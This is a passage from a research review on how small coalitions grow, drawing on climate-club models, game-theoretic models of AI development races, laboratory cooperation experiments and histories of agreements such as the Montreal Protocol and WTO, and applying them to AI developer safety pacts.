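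Nordhaus's program takes some starting membership, picks regions at random to switch sides, and accepts the change if all the regions it picked gain. It repeats this until no change succeeds or the memberships start to repeat, which happened under six of the 44 combinations. He did not use it to simulate growth from a founding group. When he started it from the countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and set no tariff, the coalition collapsed every time. He leaves open whether a real club would begin with a grand conference or with a few countries that write the rules and invite others.

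The 2015 model covers a single period, so it couldn't test a carbon price that rises over time. Nordhaus (2021), in *Dynamic climate clubs*, modeled multiple periods and concluded that tariffs combined with rapid progress in low-carbon technology could achieve governments' stated goals. Because this result depends on cheaper technology as well as tariffs, it is closer to Hale's argument that early action should lower the cost for those who follow.

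### Staying small, or growing in stages

Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, doubts that Nordhaus's club would work if it began with few members. Outsiders might retaliate, members would pay for expensive emissions cuts while cheap ones elsewhere went unmade, and some industry would move abroad. He proposes that the founders use the threat of tariffs to make every outsider adopt a fixed fraction of the founders' average carbon price, rather than try to recruit new members. The fraction would be low enough that outsiders would rather comply than start a trade war.

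In his simulation, the United States and the EU start the club, and the fraction comes out at 43%. The world then achieves 32% of the ideal cut in emissions, compared with 7% with no agreement and 9% with an ordinary club of the same two members. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of his scheme, because he assumes that the ordinary club never gains a third member. Iverson also describes a 2024 model by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour in which a core of the United States, the EU and China supports 68% of the ideal cut, but that model considers only clubs that every country joins.

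The founders in Iverson's scheme have a reason to be stricter with themselves, because the others must do 43% as much as they do. If three AI developers tested their models for twelve weeks before release, an equivalent rule would make everyone else test for about five. But the three would need a government to impose the rule.

*A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* simulates many small groups of states instead of one founding club. When states could make only a global agreement, they never reached the quorum for it. When each group could make its own agreement, it could wait until its members happened to be cooperating and then bind them to continue. Every group eventually did this. The best results came from starting with local agreements and shifting to a global one once enough states were cutting emissions (40% in the reported runs).

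However, a coalition that grows may not last. Colombo and colleagues modelled coalitions whose members cooperate only partially. They found that a small coalition can gain members over time, but that broad agreements tend to be shallower and shorter-lived than narrow ones.

### Models of AI races

Most work on AI has started from the race that a coalition would have to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as an article in 2016) gave an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. The authors look for the equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety.

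*Racing to the precipice* finds that danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also rises when the teams know more about each other. This is a concern for coalitions designed around transparency, because members who could see how close their rivals were but had promised nothing about safety might race harder. The model assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that finishing first is worth a great deal, and that the teams have no way to make an agreement.

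The Anh Han and colleagues did add agreements. Their basic game, as *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) sets it out, has two developers who compete over many rounds and choose to be safe or unsafe. They divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. Safety costs c per round, and an unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one. The row developer's payoffs in each round are:

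| | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Suppose b is 12, c is 1 and s is 2. Two safe developers get 5 each. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 3. If both rush, they get 6 each. So a developer gets more by rushing in every round, whatever the other does. The case for safety has to come from the risk of a disaster, which the full game adds.

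*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) addresses the problem that a safety rule for everyone would also slow down low-risk work that would do more good if it went faster. In its model, two developers can first agree to be safe and to accept a punishment if they break their word. More successful strategies then spread through a population of developers. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), voluntary commitments with sanctions produced high levels of whichever behaviour was best for society in all the conditions the researchers tried.

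This seems encouraging for founding coalitions, but it depends on two features of the model. Developers that cheat are punished, and each race has only two developers, so an agreement between them leaves nobody outside. A two-player game can't represent the free-rider problem that arises when three companies sign a pact and a fourth races ahead. The overview reports that the pattern of who competes with whom can change how much regulation is needed, and that most of this work treats developers as either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

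A more recent model, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), studies deals between companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence. It compares what the leader and a follower would get:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Leading is better than following once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). Here V is the value of the technology, S is the follower's share of it, I is the leader's investment, and π is the chance that all goes well, which rises with the time spent on safety research. D is the harm to each company if things go badly.

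D drops out of the last expression because both companies suffer the harm whoever leads. Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the follower gets a tenth of the value. Leading is then better than following whenever V is above 15.6. If V is 30, the leader expects to lose 8.4 and the follower 17.6, so each would rather rush. If the follower's share rises to four tenths, rushing is better only when V is above 62.5.

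On these assumptions, sharing the winnings would change a rival's wish to be first, but persuading it that a disaster would be worse than it thinks would not. The paper considers deals in which companies share intellectual property and check each other's compliance without an outside arbiter. It argues that when there are few companies, partners are easier to find and violations are easier to see, but each deal still takes work to set up and verify. The result depends on the danger being the same whichever company leads. A company that believed it was much more careful than its rivals would have another reason to rush.

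None of these AI models starts with a small coalition and calculates which outsider would join next. Hovi and colleagues do that for countries, and someone could adapt their program by replacing national income with, say, each developer's market share. But the program would also need a figure for how much each developer believes it would gain from caution. Unlike emissions or GDP, that figure isn't in any public dataset.

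## Laboratory experiments on groups that start small

People in laboratory experiments make their own decisions and take home what they earn, whereas in a simulation the modeller decides whether members keep their promises. Experiments on how groups grow usually use either the public goods game or the minimum-effort game.

### Two games and two kinds of risk

In a public goods game, each player receives some money and chooses how much to keep and how much to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, regardless of how much each paid in. Suppose twelve players have 20 tokens each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. If everyone pays in everything, each player gets 32 tokens. But players get back only about 0.13 of each token they pay in. A player who keeps all 20 while the other eleven pay in everything ends up with about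 49. Players typically start by paying in a moderate amount and then pay less and less.

In a minimum-effort game, everyone's earnings depend on the least careful player. In the version that Weber used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars:

0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone picks) − 0.10 × (own number)

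Each player earns 90 cents if they all pick 7 and 30 cents if they all pick 1. If one picks 1 and the rest pick 7, the careless player earns 30 cents and the others lose 30 cents each. Nobody gains by being less careful than the others, so there is no free riding. But 7 is a good choice only for a player who is confident that everybody else will pick it too.

Preventing accidents with AI agents may resemble the public goods game. If agents sometimes delete customers' data, each developer that tests its own agents properly prevents some of the accidents, whatever the others do. Stopping chatbots from helping with biological weapons is closer to the minimum-effort game, because a terrorist needs only one chatbot that will help.

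The incentives in Weber's game may resemble those of AI developers less closely than the risks do. A player who drops from 7 to 1 while everyone else stays at 7 earns 30 cents instead of 90, whereas a developer that cuts corners may gain by releasing its model earlier. Weber's players would have had a reason to free ride if he had added a bonus of more than 60 cents for being the only careless player.

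### Growing a careful group

Small groups do far better at the minimum-effort game than large ones. In the earlier experiments that Weber collected, the lowest number chosen in the fifth round was 7 in 86% of pairs, compared with 18% of groups of three. The lowest number was never above 3 in groups of six, and in all 14 groups of eight or more, somebody chose 1.

Weber tested whether a large group could be careful if it began as a pair. Each session had 12 students, who could not talk to one another. In five control sessions, all 12 played from the start, for 12 rounds. In 12 other sessions, two students played first and the rest joined over 22 rounds, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew. In nine of those sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round, and the existing players knew this. In the other three, the newcomers had waited in another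 room and knew nothing about the group's history.

The lowest number fell to 1 in all five control sessions. In all three sessions where newcomers hadn't seen the history, it fell to 1 by the time the group had eight members. In the nine sessions with a visible history, the lowest number when the group first reached 12 members was 7 in three sessions, 1 in another three, and 5, 4 and 3 in one session each.

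No earlier experiment with this game had produced a large group that picked 7, so three out of nine is impressive. But the experiment was small, and when Weber treats each session as a single observation, the difference between the groups with a visible history and the control groups isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Growth was risky even when newcomers knew the history, since six of the nine groups became less careful as they grew. Across all the growing groups, 24 of the 34 drops in the lowest number happened in a round when somebody joined.

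A visible record helps only if the record is good. In one session, players came to expect the lowest number to fall by one whenever the group grew, and several lowered their own choices in advance. A coalition that published audits showing its standards slipping with each new member might create the same expectation.

In a separate experiment, Weber let one participant in each session act as a manager and decide how fast the group would grow. All four managers grew their groups too quickly, and the lowest number fell. Two of them started again, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. This suggests that founders may not see the need for patience until growing too quickly has already caused a loss.

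Weber's newcomers had no choice about joining. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge. Larger groups could earn more in this version of the game. Large, careful groups formed in most of their communities. They grew from small "seed" groups, which seemed to establish that everyone should make the maximum effort and that nobody should panic when somebody fell short. Players who had doubts at first eventually went along.

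If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, these results support letting newcomers inspect the founders' safety record before they join. If three founders kept their test results private, newcomers would join in much the same position as the students who had waited in another room.

### Groups that choose their members

A group in a public goods game faces free riders as well as nervous newcomers. In *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, Charness and Yang (2008) let players expel free riders. The working paper led to a 2014 article, *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods*, which also reports very high contributions.

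In the 2008 version, nine people began in three groups of three, and each person received 25 tokens per round. After every three rounds, they saw the average contribution of each member of their own group and the overall average for each other group. They could then leave their group, expel members by majority vote, or merge with another group if at least 60% of the members on each side agreed. Expelled players could later join a group again. After 15 rounds, the experimenters mixed the players and ran the process once more.

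For 63 of the players, the multiplier on the pot rose with the size of the group, from about 1.3 for two members to about 2.6 for nine. If everyone contributed everything, each member would get 40 tokens in a group of four and 64 in a group of nine. For another 54 players, the multiplier stopped rising at four members, so each member of a fully cooperative group of nine would get the same 40 tokens as in a group of four.

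Players contributed 91% of their tokens when the multiplier kept rising and 84% when it stopped at four. These figures exclude players without a group and the last three rounds of each run. In fixed groups, where nobody could leave or be expelled, contributions fell to between 20% and 30% by the end.

The multiplier made a much bigger difference to the size of the groups. The experimenters recorded each society's groups ten times. A group of six or more existed in 46 of 70 records when the multiplier kept rising, but in only 7 of 60 when it stopped rising at four members. In that case a fifth member brought no extra earnings and might free-ride, so it made sense to stop at four. AI founders may likewise stop adding members early unless their club good grows with the membership.

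Expulsion worked partly because expelled players could return. Charness and Yang count 39 of the 117 players as reformed, meaning they contributed little at first and nearly everything later. A coalition that banned members for life after one violation would lose members like these.

These groups also grew faster than Weber's. When the multiplier kept rising, six of the seven societies had a group of seven or more after three votes. Weber found that growth should be slow, but his groups had to accept whoever came next on the schedule, while Charness and Yang's players could look at a newcomer's record and refuse. A free rider in a public goods game also does less damage than a careless player in a minimum-effort game. Slow entry probably matters most when founders can't screen newcomers and when a single bad member can spoil the result for everyone.

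### Choosing a group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach asked in 2006 whether people would choose to join a group whose members could punish them. In their experiment, 84 participants, divided into seven sets of 12, played 30 rounds. In each round, every player chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with the others in their set who chose the same group. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Before choosing again, everyone saw how both groups had done on average.

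The share of players who chose the group with sanctions rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the last. By then, members of that group contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other group.

In the first round, the founders of the group with sanctions earned an average of 39 tokens, compared with 44 for those who had chosen to avoid sanctions. By the last round they earned 51, compared with 42. Players moved to the group with sanctions as they saw its members earn more, but the early members had to accept lower earnings first, which makes them the closest laboratory equivalent to enthusiasts.

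In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, the results met all of their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the members did not earn significantly more than the outsiders. In the other laboratories, between 81% and 97% of players chose sanctions in the last round.

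The initial reluctance did not replicate. In all seven laboratories, more than half of the players chose sanctions in the first round. But these early members again earned less than the outsiders at first, and in Valencia they did not move ahead until after the tenth round. A frontier developer might similarly lose important customers before it benefited from caution.

Part of the gap between the two groups probably comes from who was in them. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of such experiments, distinguishes the effect of an imposed institution from its effect when people choose it. Only six of the original 84 players were still in the group without sanctions at the end, and they may have been the most determined free riders. If members of an AI coalition are safer than outsiders, that alone won't show that the coalition made them safer.

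### When outsiders share the benefit

In the experiments by Gürerk and his colleagues and by Charness and Yang, each group divides its pot only among its own members. This makes the pot a club good and makes it easier for the group to grow. An experiment that let outsiders share the benefit would be a better test for AI safety.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, ran a laboratory experiment in which groups of four played together for 20 rounds, with 20 points each per round. Players first said whether they wanted to join an organisation. Those who did then voted on whether to launch it, and a single no vote could stop it. Members split the organisation's cost of 2 points. Once it was running, they had to contribute all their points to a shared pot, while outsiders could contribute nothing and still get a full share.

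In one version, every player received 0.4 points for each point in the pot. This is the same ratio of return to contribution as in the earlier example of the eight developers, so Barrett's formula again predicts a coalition of three. In the other version, every player received 0.65 points for each point in the pot, and the formula predicts a coalition of two.

The table shows what members and outsiders would earn if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the willing players launched the organisation. Without an organisation, each player would earn 20 points if nobody contributed.

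| Value of a point in the pot | Willing players | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

Players usually refused to launch an organisation that left somebody out, even when they would have gained by launching it. As a result, organisations formed less often than the theory predicts but were larger. All four players were members in 83% of the organisations formed in the 0.4 version and 68% of those formed in the 0.65 version.

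Kosfeld and colleagues explain this by fairness. Three willing players in the 0.4 version could earn 23.3 points each by forming an organisation, but the fourth would earn 44 at their expense. A simpler reason may be that they had little to lose by refusing. When no organisation formed in that version, players still contributed an average of 4.2 points, which would give each of them about 22.5. They were also going to play with the same people again, so refusing in one round might persuade the fourth player to join in the next.

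Either way, the standard theory has trouble explaining the result. The eight developers would not have carried out a threat to stop being cautious if one of them left, but Kosfeld's players did something similar much of the time when they refused to start an organisation. Refusing to start an organisation is easier than shutting down one that is working, though, and a player who refused could try again a few minutes later, while developers might wait years for another chance to agree.

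The all-or-nothing approach gets harder as the group grows. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, found that attempts to form an institution were about 45% more likely to fail in larger groups than in smaller ones, although people's preferences were similar. They point to the voting rule and to holdouts who became less willing to change their minds. They conclude that the earlier results from small groups don't carry over to larger ones.

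These experiments suggest that founders may reject a pact that does not bind a major rival, even if they would benefit from it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem willing to proceed without Meta, perhaps because their standards body would mostly build on promises they have already made, so leaving a rival out adds little disadvantage. A promise to delay every new model by three months would be a harder test of that willingness.

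### From students to developers

The stakes in all these experiments are low. Kosfeld's participants averaged €23.90 for about two hours, and Weber's could earn at most 90 cents a round. People may be more willing to punish free riders, or to turn down a profitable deal because it's unfair, when doing so costs them only a few cents. A company's directors also have to answer to shareholders, who may not share their sense of fairness.

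The players were also equals, in that any member of a group with sanctions could punish any other at the same price. Among AI developers, Google could punish a start-up more easily than the start-up could punish Google. The experimenters reported contributions accurately and almost immediately, whereas a developer might hide a skipped safety test for months.

All players in these games also know how much they gain from cooperating. In the minimum-effort game, a sceptic who doubted that their own caution mattered would pick 1, and the careful players would lose money. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of being a sceptic, independently of the others. A pair then has an 81% chance of containing no sceptics, while a group of 12 has a 28% chance. Showing newcomers the group's history would help those who are unsure what the others will do, but it might not persuade those who think the danger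 is imaginary.

Players did not have to give up anything to join beyond what the rules of the game required. Those who avoided sanctions could do well for a few rounds, but they could not use that lead to take the other group's tokens or stop it from playing. By contrast, a developer that stays out of a coalition may win customers and hire away the members' researchers, which would make the founders' early losses harder to recover.

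The last three rounds of Charness and Yang's experiment are the closest any of these experiments comes to a race with a finish line. They came after the final vote, so nobody could be expelled for what they did in them, and contributions dropped sharply among players who had been contributing nearly everything. A developer that believed its next model would settle the race might treat that release as the last round.

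## Case histories of agreements founded by a few states

A government that joins an agreement late may have to shut down an industry or open its reactors to inspectors, so its choice is better evidence of behaviour when the stakes are high than a student's choice in a laboratory. The table lists five agreements that began with a limited group of founders.

| Agreement | Founders | Later membership | What an outsider loses | How a state gets in |
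|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 46 signatories, 1987–88 | 197 | Trade with members in the controlled chemicals | By ratifying |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 supplier states, 1975 | About 48 | A say in the rules for nuclear exports | Consensus of the members |
| Financial Action Task Force | 16 members, convened by the G7 in 1989 | About 40 | A say in the rules against money laundering | Consensus of the members |
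| GATT, later the WTO | 23 states, 1947 | More than 160 | Guaranteed access to members' markets | Negotiation with the members |
| G7 Climate Club | The G7, 2022 | 46 | Very little | By accepting its stated aims |

### The Montreal Protocol and its penalties

Refrigerators and aerosol sprays around the world once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs reach the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that a tonne of these chemicals does the same damage wherever it is released, and that the ozone layer is a classic public good. Theory would therefore predict a lot of free riding.

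Governments began negotiating in 1981 but for years couldn't agree on binding limits on CFCs. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols and wanted others to do the same, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986, DuPont, a major American producer, announced that it could have substitutes on the market within five years if the incentives were right. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was modest at first. It required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze those of three related chemicals, called halons.

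*Status of Ratification*, a copy of the UN's ratification table kept by Taiwan's National Development Council, lists 46 signatories and 197 parties to the Montreal Protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that some joined very late, including Angola in 2000, Afghanistan in 2004 and Andorra in 2009.

Staying out was expensive for a country that used or exported these chemicals. Under *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, members had to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, which came to include refrigerators and car air conditioners. They promised to look into banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as electronics cleaned with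 CFCs.

South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the OECD's best example of a country that these penalties persuaded to join. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adapting to cost far more than any aid it would receive. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989 and risked losing its main markets in the United States and Europe.

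A year later, a panel of experts told the members that a ban on goods made with CFCs wasn't worth attempting. The chemicals left no detectable trace in many electronic products, and finding traces in other goods would have cost much more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified. The members dropped the idea. So they could not have carried out the threat that probably worried Korean exporters most. The threat helped to bring Korea in because Korea had to decide before anyone had checked whether the ban could be enforced. A coalition of governments that threatened to keep out software written with an unsafe AI model would have similar trouble detecting it, and outsiders might check whether the ban could be enforced before deciding whether to join.

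Article 4 also contains an exemption that the founders of an AI agreement could copy. An outsider that meets the protocol's limits and submits data to prove it may trade with members as if it had joined. The protocol therefore penalizes countries for failing to comply rather than for refusing to sign. Founders could treat a company like Meta, which dislikes common rule-setters but makes its own safety promises, in the same way.

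### A fund, a grace period and stricter rules

The penalties weren't enough to bring in poorer countries. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply, yet few apart from Mexico joined before 1990. They expected to use much more as their people bought refrigerators, and they didn't see why they should pay for a problem richer countries had caused. India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's population, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

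The protocol's members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay the extra costs of complying. It had $240 million for its first three years, a third of it to cover India and China. Developing and developed countries each got seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and if it had to vote, a decision needed two-thirds of each group. By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside had a combined population of about 120 million and no significant producers.

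The OECD credits the combination of the fund and the trade penalties. The fund brought in India and China, which gave the agreement critical mass. The trade penalties then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else, because so few outsiders were left to trade with. This is close to the tipping that Heal and Kunreuther describe. The same incentive needn't work on every outsider, since Korea feared for its exports while India and China wanted money.

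The rules became much stricter as membership grew. In 1987, developed countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, but by 1992 they had agreed to eliminate nearly all of it by the end of 1995. Members can vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the new dates bind every member, including those that voted against. In practice they decide by consensus, but a country that wants to hold out knows that it could lose a vote. Majority voting is one way to address the weakness of sequential construction, which is that newcomers with a veto can block stricter rules. Countries joined even though they had to accept obligations that they couldn't foresee.

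An amendment that adds a new chemical, however, binds only the members that ratify it. Members that haven't ratified it count as outsiders for trade in that chemical, so each amendment starts a smaller group within the protocol. In 1997, when the protocol had 163 members, 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and only 72 had ratified the 1992 one. Both amendments and the protocol itself later reached 197 members.

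In the short run, membership in the Montreal Protocol was a poor guide to whether a country was cutting its consumption or reporting it. Between 1986 and 1994, the European Union cut its consumption of the original CFCs and halons by 88%, while China's rose by 95% and India's nearly tripled. The protocol's grace period for developing countries allowed both increases. Of the 161 countries that should have reported their figures for 1995, only 113 had done so by August 1997.

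Enforcement among members was also gentle. A committee of ten members investigates suspected violations and recommends a response, but only the full membership can act. In the early cases, which included Russia, Latvia and Lithuania, the countries reported themselves, and the main response was to help them get funding. Smugglers sold an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. More recently, as Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note in their work on trade agreements and the protocol, scientists traced a rise in emissions of CFC-11, one of the original five, to China. An AI coalition might not survive with enforcement this gentle, because a single developer that hides a dangerous model could do damage that later compliance would not repair, whereas a country that smuggles CFCs delays the ozone layer's recovery only a little.

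### Whether they would have joined anyway

CFCs turned out to have acceptable alternatives, although American industry had insisted that they did not. Electronics companies, for instance, found cleaning methods that were often cheaper as well as less harmful. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no related chemicals to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it had raised that estimate to 49%. So perhaps countries joined because giving up CFCs had become cheap, and would have done so without the penalties and the fund.

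The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the Montreal Protocol's first targets only formalized what its founders were going to do anyway. Their evidence was that countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s roughly in proportion to national income, as one would expect if each country did only what suited it. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that most of their emissions data were estimates, which showed larger cuts than the countries had reported to the UN. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments had those estimates at the time, so they were the right data for studying governments' decisions.

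That reply seems to me a weak defence of the cuts themselves. Governments' beliefs about one another help explain their choices, but a cut that didn't happen isn't evidence that a country was willing to make it. Still, the suspicion is reasonable, because other treaties have recorded changes already under way. Most signatories of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions had made the required 30% cut, or were well on their way to it, when they adopted the agreement.

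The argument also explains the founders better than it explains the countries that came later. India and China set conditions and joined once the others had met them. Korea was expanding its production shortly before it agreed to stop. The fall in costs was also partly a result of the protocol itself. DuPont had said it needed incentives, and a promise by the largest markets to stop buying CFCs was a strong one. Some of the companies that had lobbied against the protocol later made money from substitutes and lobbied for stricter limits. This history fits well with Hale's account of early action, in which the first movers make it cheaper for others to follow.

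The effect of the trade penalties is harder to judge. The OECD considers it impossible to separate from the effects of everything else, and a 2003 study by Kurt Beron, James Murdoch and Wim Vijverberg disputes that the penalties made the protocol more attractive to join. Korea also stood to gain technical help and a grace period from joining. I think the evidence is strongest for the fund, because two large countries made it an explicit condition of joining.

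### Coalitions that choose their members

Any state can join the Montreal Protocol by ratifying it, but the founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group kept control over who could join. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on what they would export and to whom. They feared that if one supplier asked for safeguards, a buyer would go to another.

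The group has no power to punish anyone, and its guidelines aren't legally binding. Each member applies them through its own export licences. The members tightened the guidelines in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Since then they have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers.

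A country therefore has to accept safeguards to buy from the group's members, but it doesn't have to be a member itself. In 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the group exempted India from the 1992 rule, even though India has nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption opened most of the trade to India without giving it a vote in the group. India applied for membership in 2016 and still hasn't been admitted. China has resisted, arguing that members should belong to the treaty, and one objection is enough because the group admits newcomers by consensus.

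The dispute is partly about principle and partly about rivalry, and it is hard to tell which matters more. If India got in, it could use the same consensus rule to keep out Pakistan, which has also applied. A coalition of AI developers that admitted members by consensus would give each founder the power to block its competitors from joining. The group's growth from seven members to 48 is weak evidence that it persuaded anyone. Many of the later members were European countries that joined after the Cold War, when they were aligning themselves with Western institutions generally, and they might have adopted the same export rules for that reason alone.

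The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force at a summit in Paris in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force wrote forty recommendations for banks and governments. It now has about 40 members, but some 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies.

In 2000 the task force began to publish the names of places it considered uncooperative. It can't fine a country, but when it lists one, foreign banks check payments from there more closely or stop handling them, and honest businesses face delays and fees. By 2006 every place on that first list had done enough to come off it. The task force has since replaced it with new lists, which have included some of its own members, such as Turkey and South Africa. It has also made its rules stricter, extending them first to the financing of terrorism and later to cryptocurrencies.

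Pressure from the United States is the obvious rival explanation for why small countries passed new banking laws. Banks everywhere need access to dollars, and after the attacks of September 2001 the United States had its own reasons to punish countries with lax controls. Small countries may have feared American punishment more than being listed. With the list, though, banks and governments could at least see which countries to worry about without each having to investigate.

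This is a promising model for founding AI developers who expect rivals to refuse membership. Suppose a standards body published test results for every major model, including those of developers that had never joined. Insurers could then charge careless developers more, and large customers could avoid them. Outsiders would adopt the coalition's rules without joining, much as in Iverson's scheme, except that private companies would impose the penalty. The approach would fail if customers didn't care, and a list drawn up by three companies would look like an attack on their competitors.

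The founders of the world trade system demanded more of newcomers than they had accepted themselves. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began with 23 countries that swapped tariff cuts in 1947, and its members moved into the World Trade Organization in 1995. A country that wants to join has to negotiate its terms, and any member can ask it for concessions. China negotiated for fifteen years before joining in 2001 and accepted rules that no founder had faced, including a twelve-year period in which other members could more easily block sudden increases in its exports.

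China had traded with members on good terms before that. The United States gave it low tariffs, but Congress could have refused to renew them in any year, and China made major concessions to make them secure. Dozens of former colonies, by contrast, joined GATT after independence with hardly any negotiation, because the agreement had already covered them under colonial rule. They count as members, but their joining is weak evidence of whether outsiders found the deal attractive.

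Entry terms that get stricter over time give outsiders a reason to join early, which they lack in Barrett's model, but also make the last holdouts harder to recruit. Trade rules have expanded greatly since 1947, when they mostly concerned tariffs on goods, but the WTO has struggled to agree on large new bargains because its many members decide by consensus. A member that wins a complaint can retaliate against the country that broke the rules. That threat has weakened since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so a losing country can now file an appeal that nobody will hear.

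### Climate clubs that remained forums

Lutz Weischer, Jennifer Morgan and Milap Patel reviewed seventeen climate clubs in 2012 and concluded that they were little more than forums for political dialogue. Steinar Andresen, who examined several groups outside the UN climate talks, called them "discussion clubs" that had done very little to cut emissions.

Later clubs have done no better at making binding deals. Unger cites a 2023 study of 93 climate alliances that found few had concrete goals and even fewer had numerical ones. The G7's Climate Club has grown well beyond the G7, but countries that stay out lose only a place in its technical discussions.

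An agreement can gain members easily when joining requires little of them. About 160 countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030. After four years, only a few had made concrete plans, and fewer could show verifiable reductions. If an AI safety declaration attracts dozens of signatures within months, the most likely explanation is that signing requires little.

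Climate clubs have still done useful work, such as training officials, sharing technical knowledge and drawing attention to neglected pollutants. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, for example, spent years pressing countries to carry out the Montreal Protocol. An AI group that did similar work, such as teaching small developers how to run safety tests, might be worth having even if it never restrained anyone.

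The climate clubs may have stagnated because they had no penalties or funds, or because climate change is a harder problem than ozone and no design would have worked. CFCs came from a small industry with substitutes on the way, whereas most of the economy runs on fossil fuels. We can't tell which explanation is right from the clubs alone, because none of them tried penalties.

### Selection bias and the forgotten treaties

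The Montreal Protocol and the WTO appear in studies of small coalitions because they became large. A coalition that dissolved after two meetings may not have left enough documents for historians to study. This creates selection bias, because the coalitions studied differ systematically from small coalitions as a whole.

Studying only the coalitions that grew can be misleading. Suppose states founded 50 coalitions, 40 of which threatened outsiders with penalties. Ten coalitions grew, and eight of those had penalties. Someone who studied only those ten would find penalties in 80% of them and might conclude that penalties work. But 32 of the 40 coalitions that didn't grow also had penalties, so the share that grew was one in five both with and without penalties.

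A study of how agreements grow should count the failures too. *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic* (Morin, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) does so for 647 environmental treaties, both obscure and famous, that states concluded between 1945 and 2015. For example, a 1993 convention on industrial accidents is open to new members but had stayed at 18 parties for a decade.

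Morin and colleagues counted the provisions in each treaty that restrict trade and the countries that joined after the treaty took effect. According to the working paper version of their study, a treaty of average length and age with no trade provisions would gain six or seven members. Each additional restriction is associated with about 15% more new members. Provisions that make trade easier show no clear link with later membership. The researchers suggest that governments, or the industries that lobby them, may react more strongly to a threatened loss than to a possible gain.

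Other features of a treaty had larger associations with later membership. Treaties with a funding mechanism gained about two and a half times as many later members as those without one, and treaties that the United States had helped to found gained nearly five times as many. Provisions for enforcing compliance made no clear difference, which fits Barrett's theory that better enforcement among members doesn't attract new ones. The American figure fits the view that great powers bring others in, though we can't tell from it whether they do so by pressure or by offering a large market.

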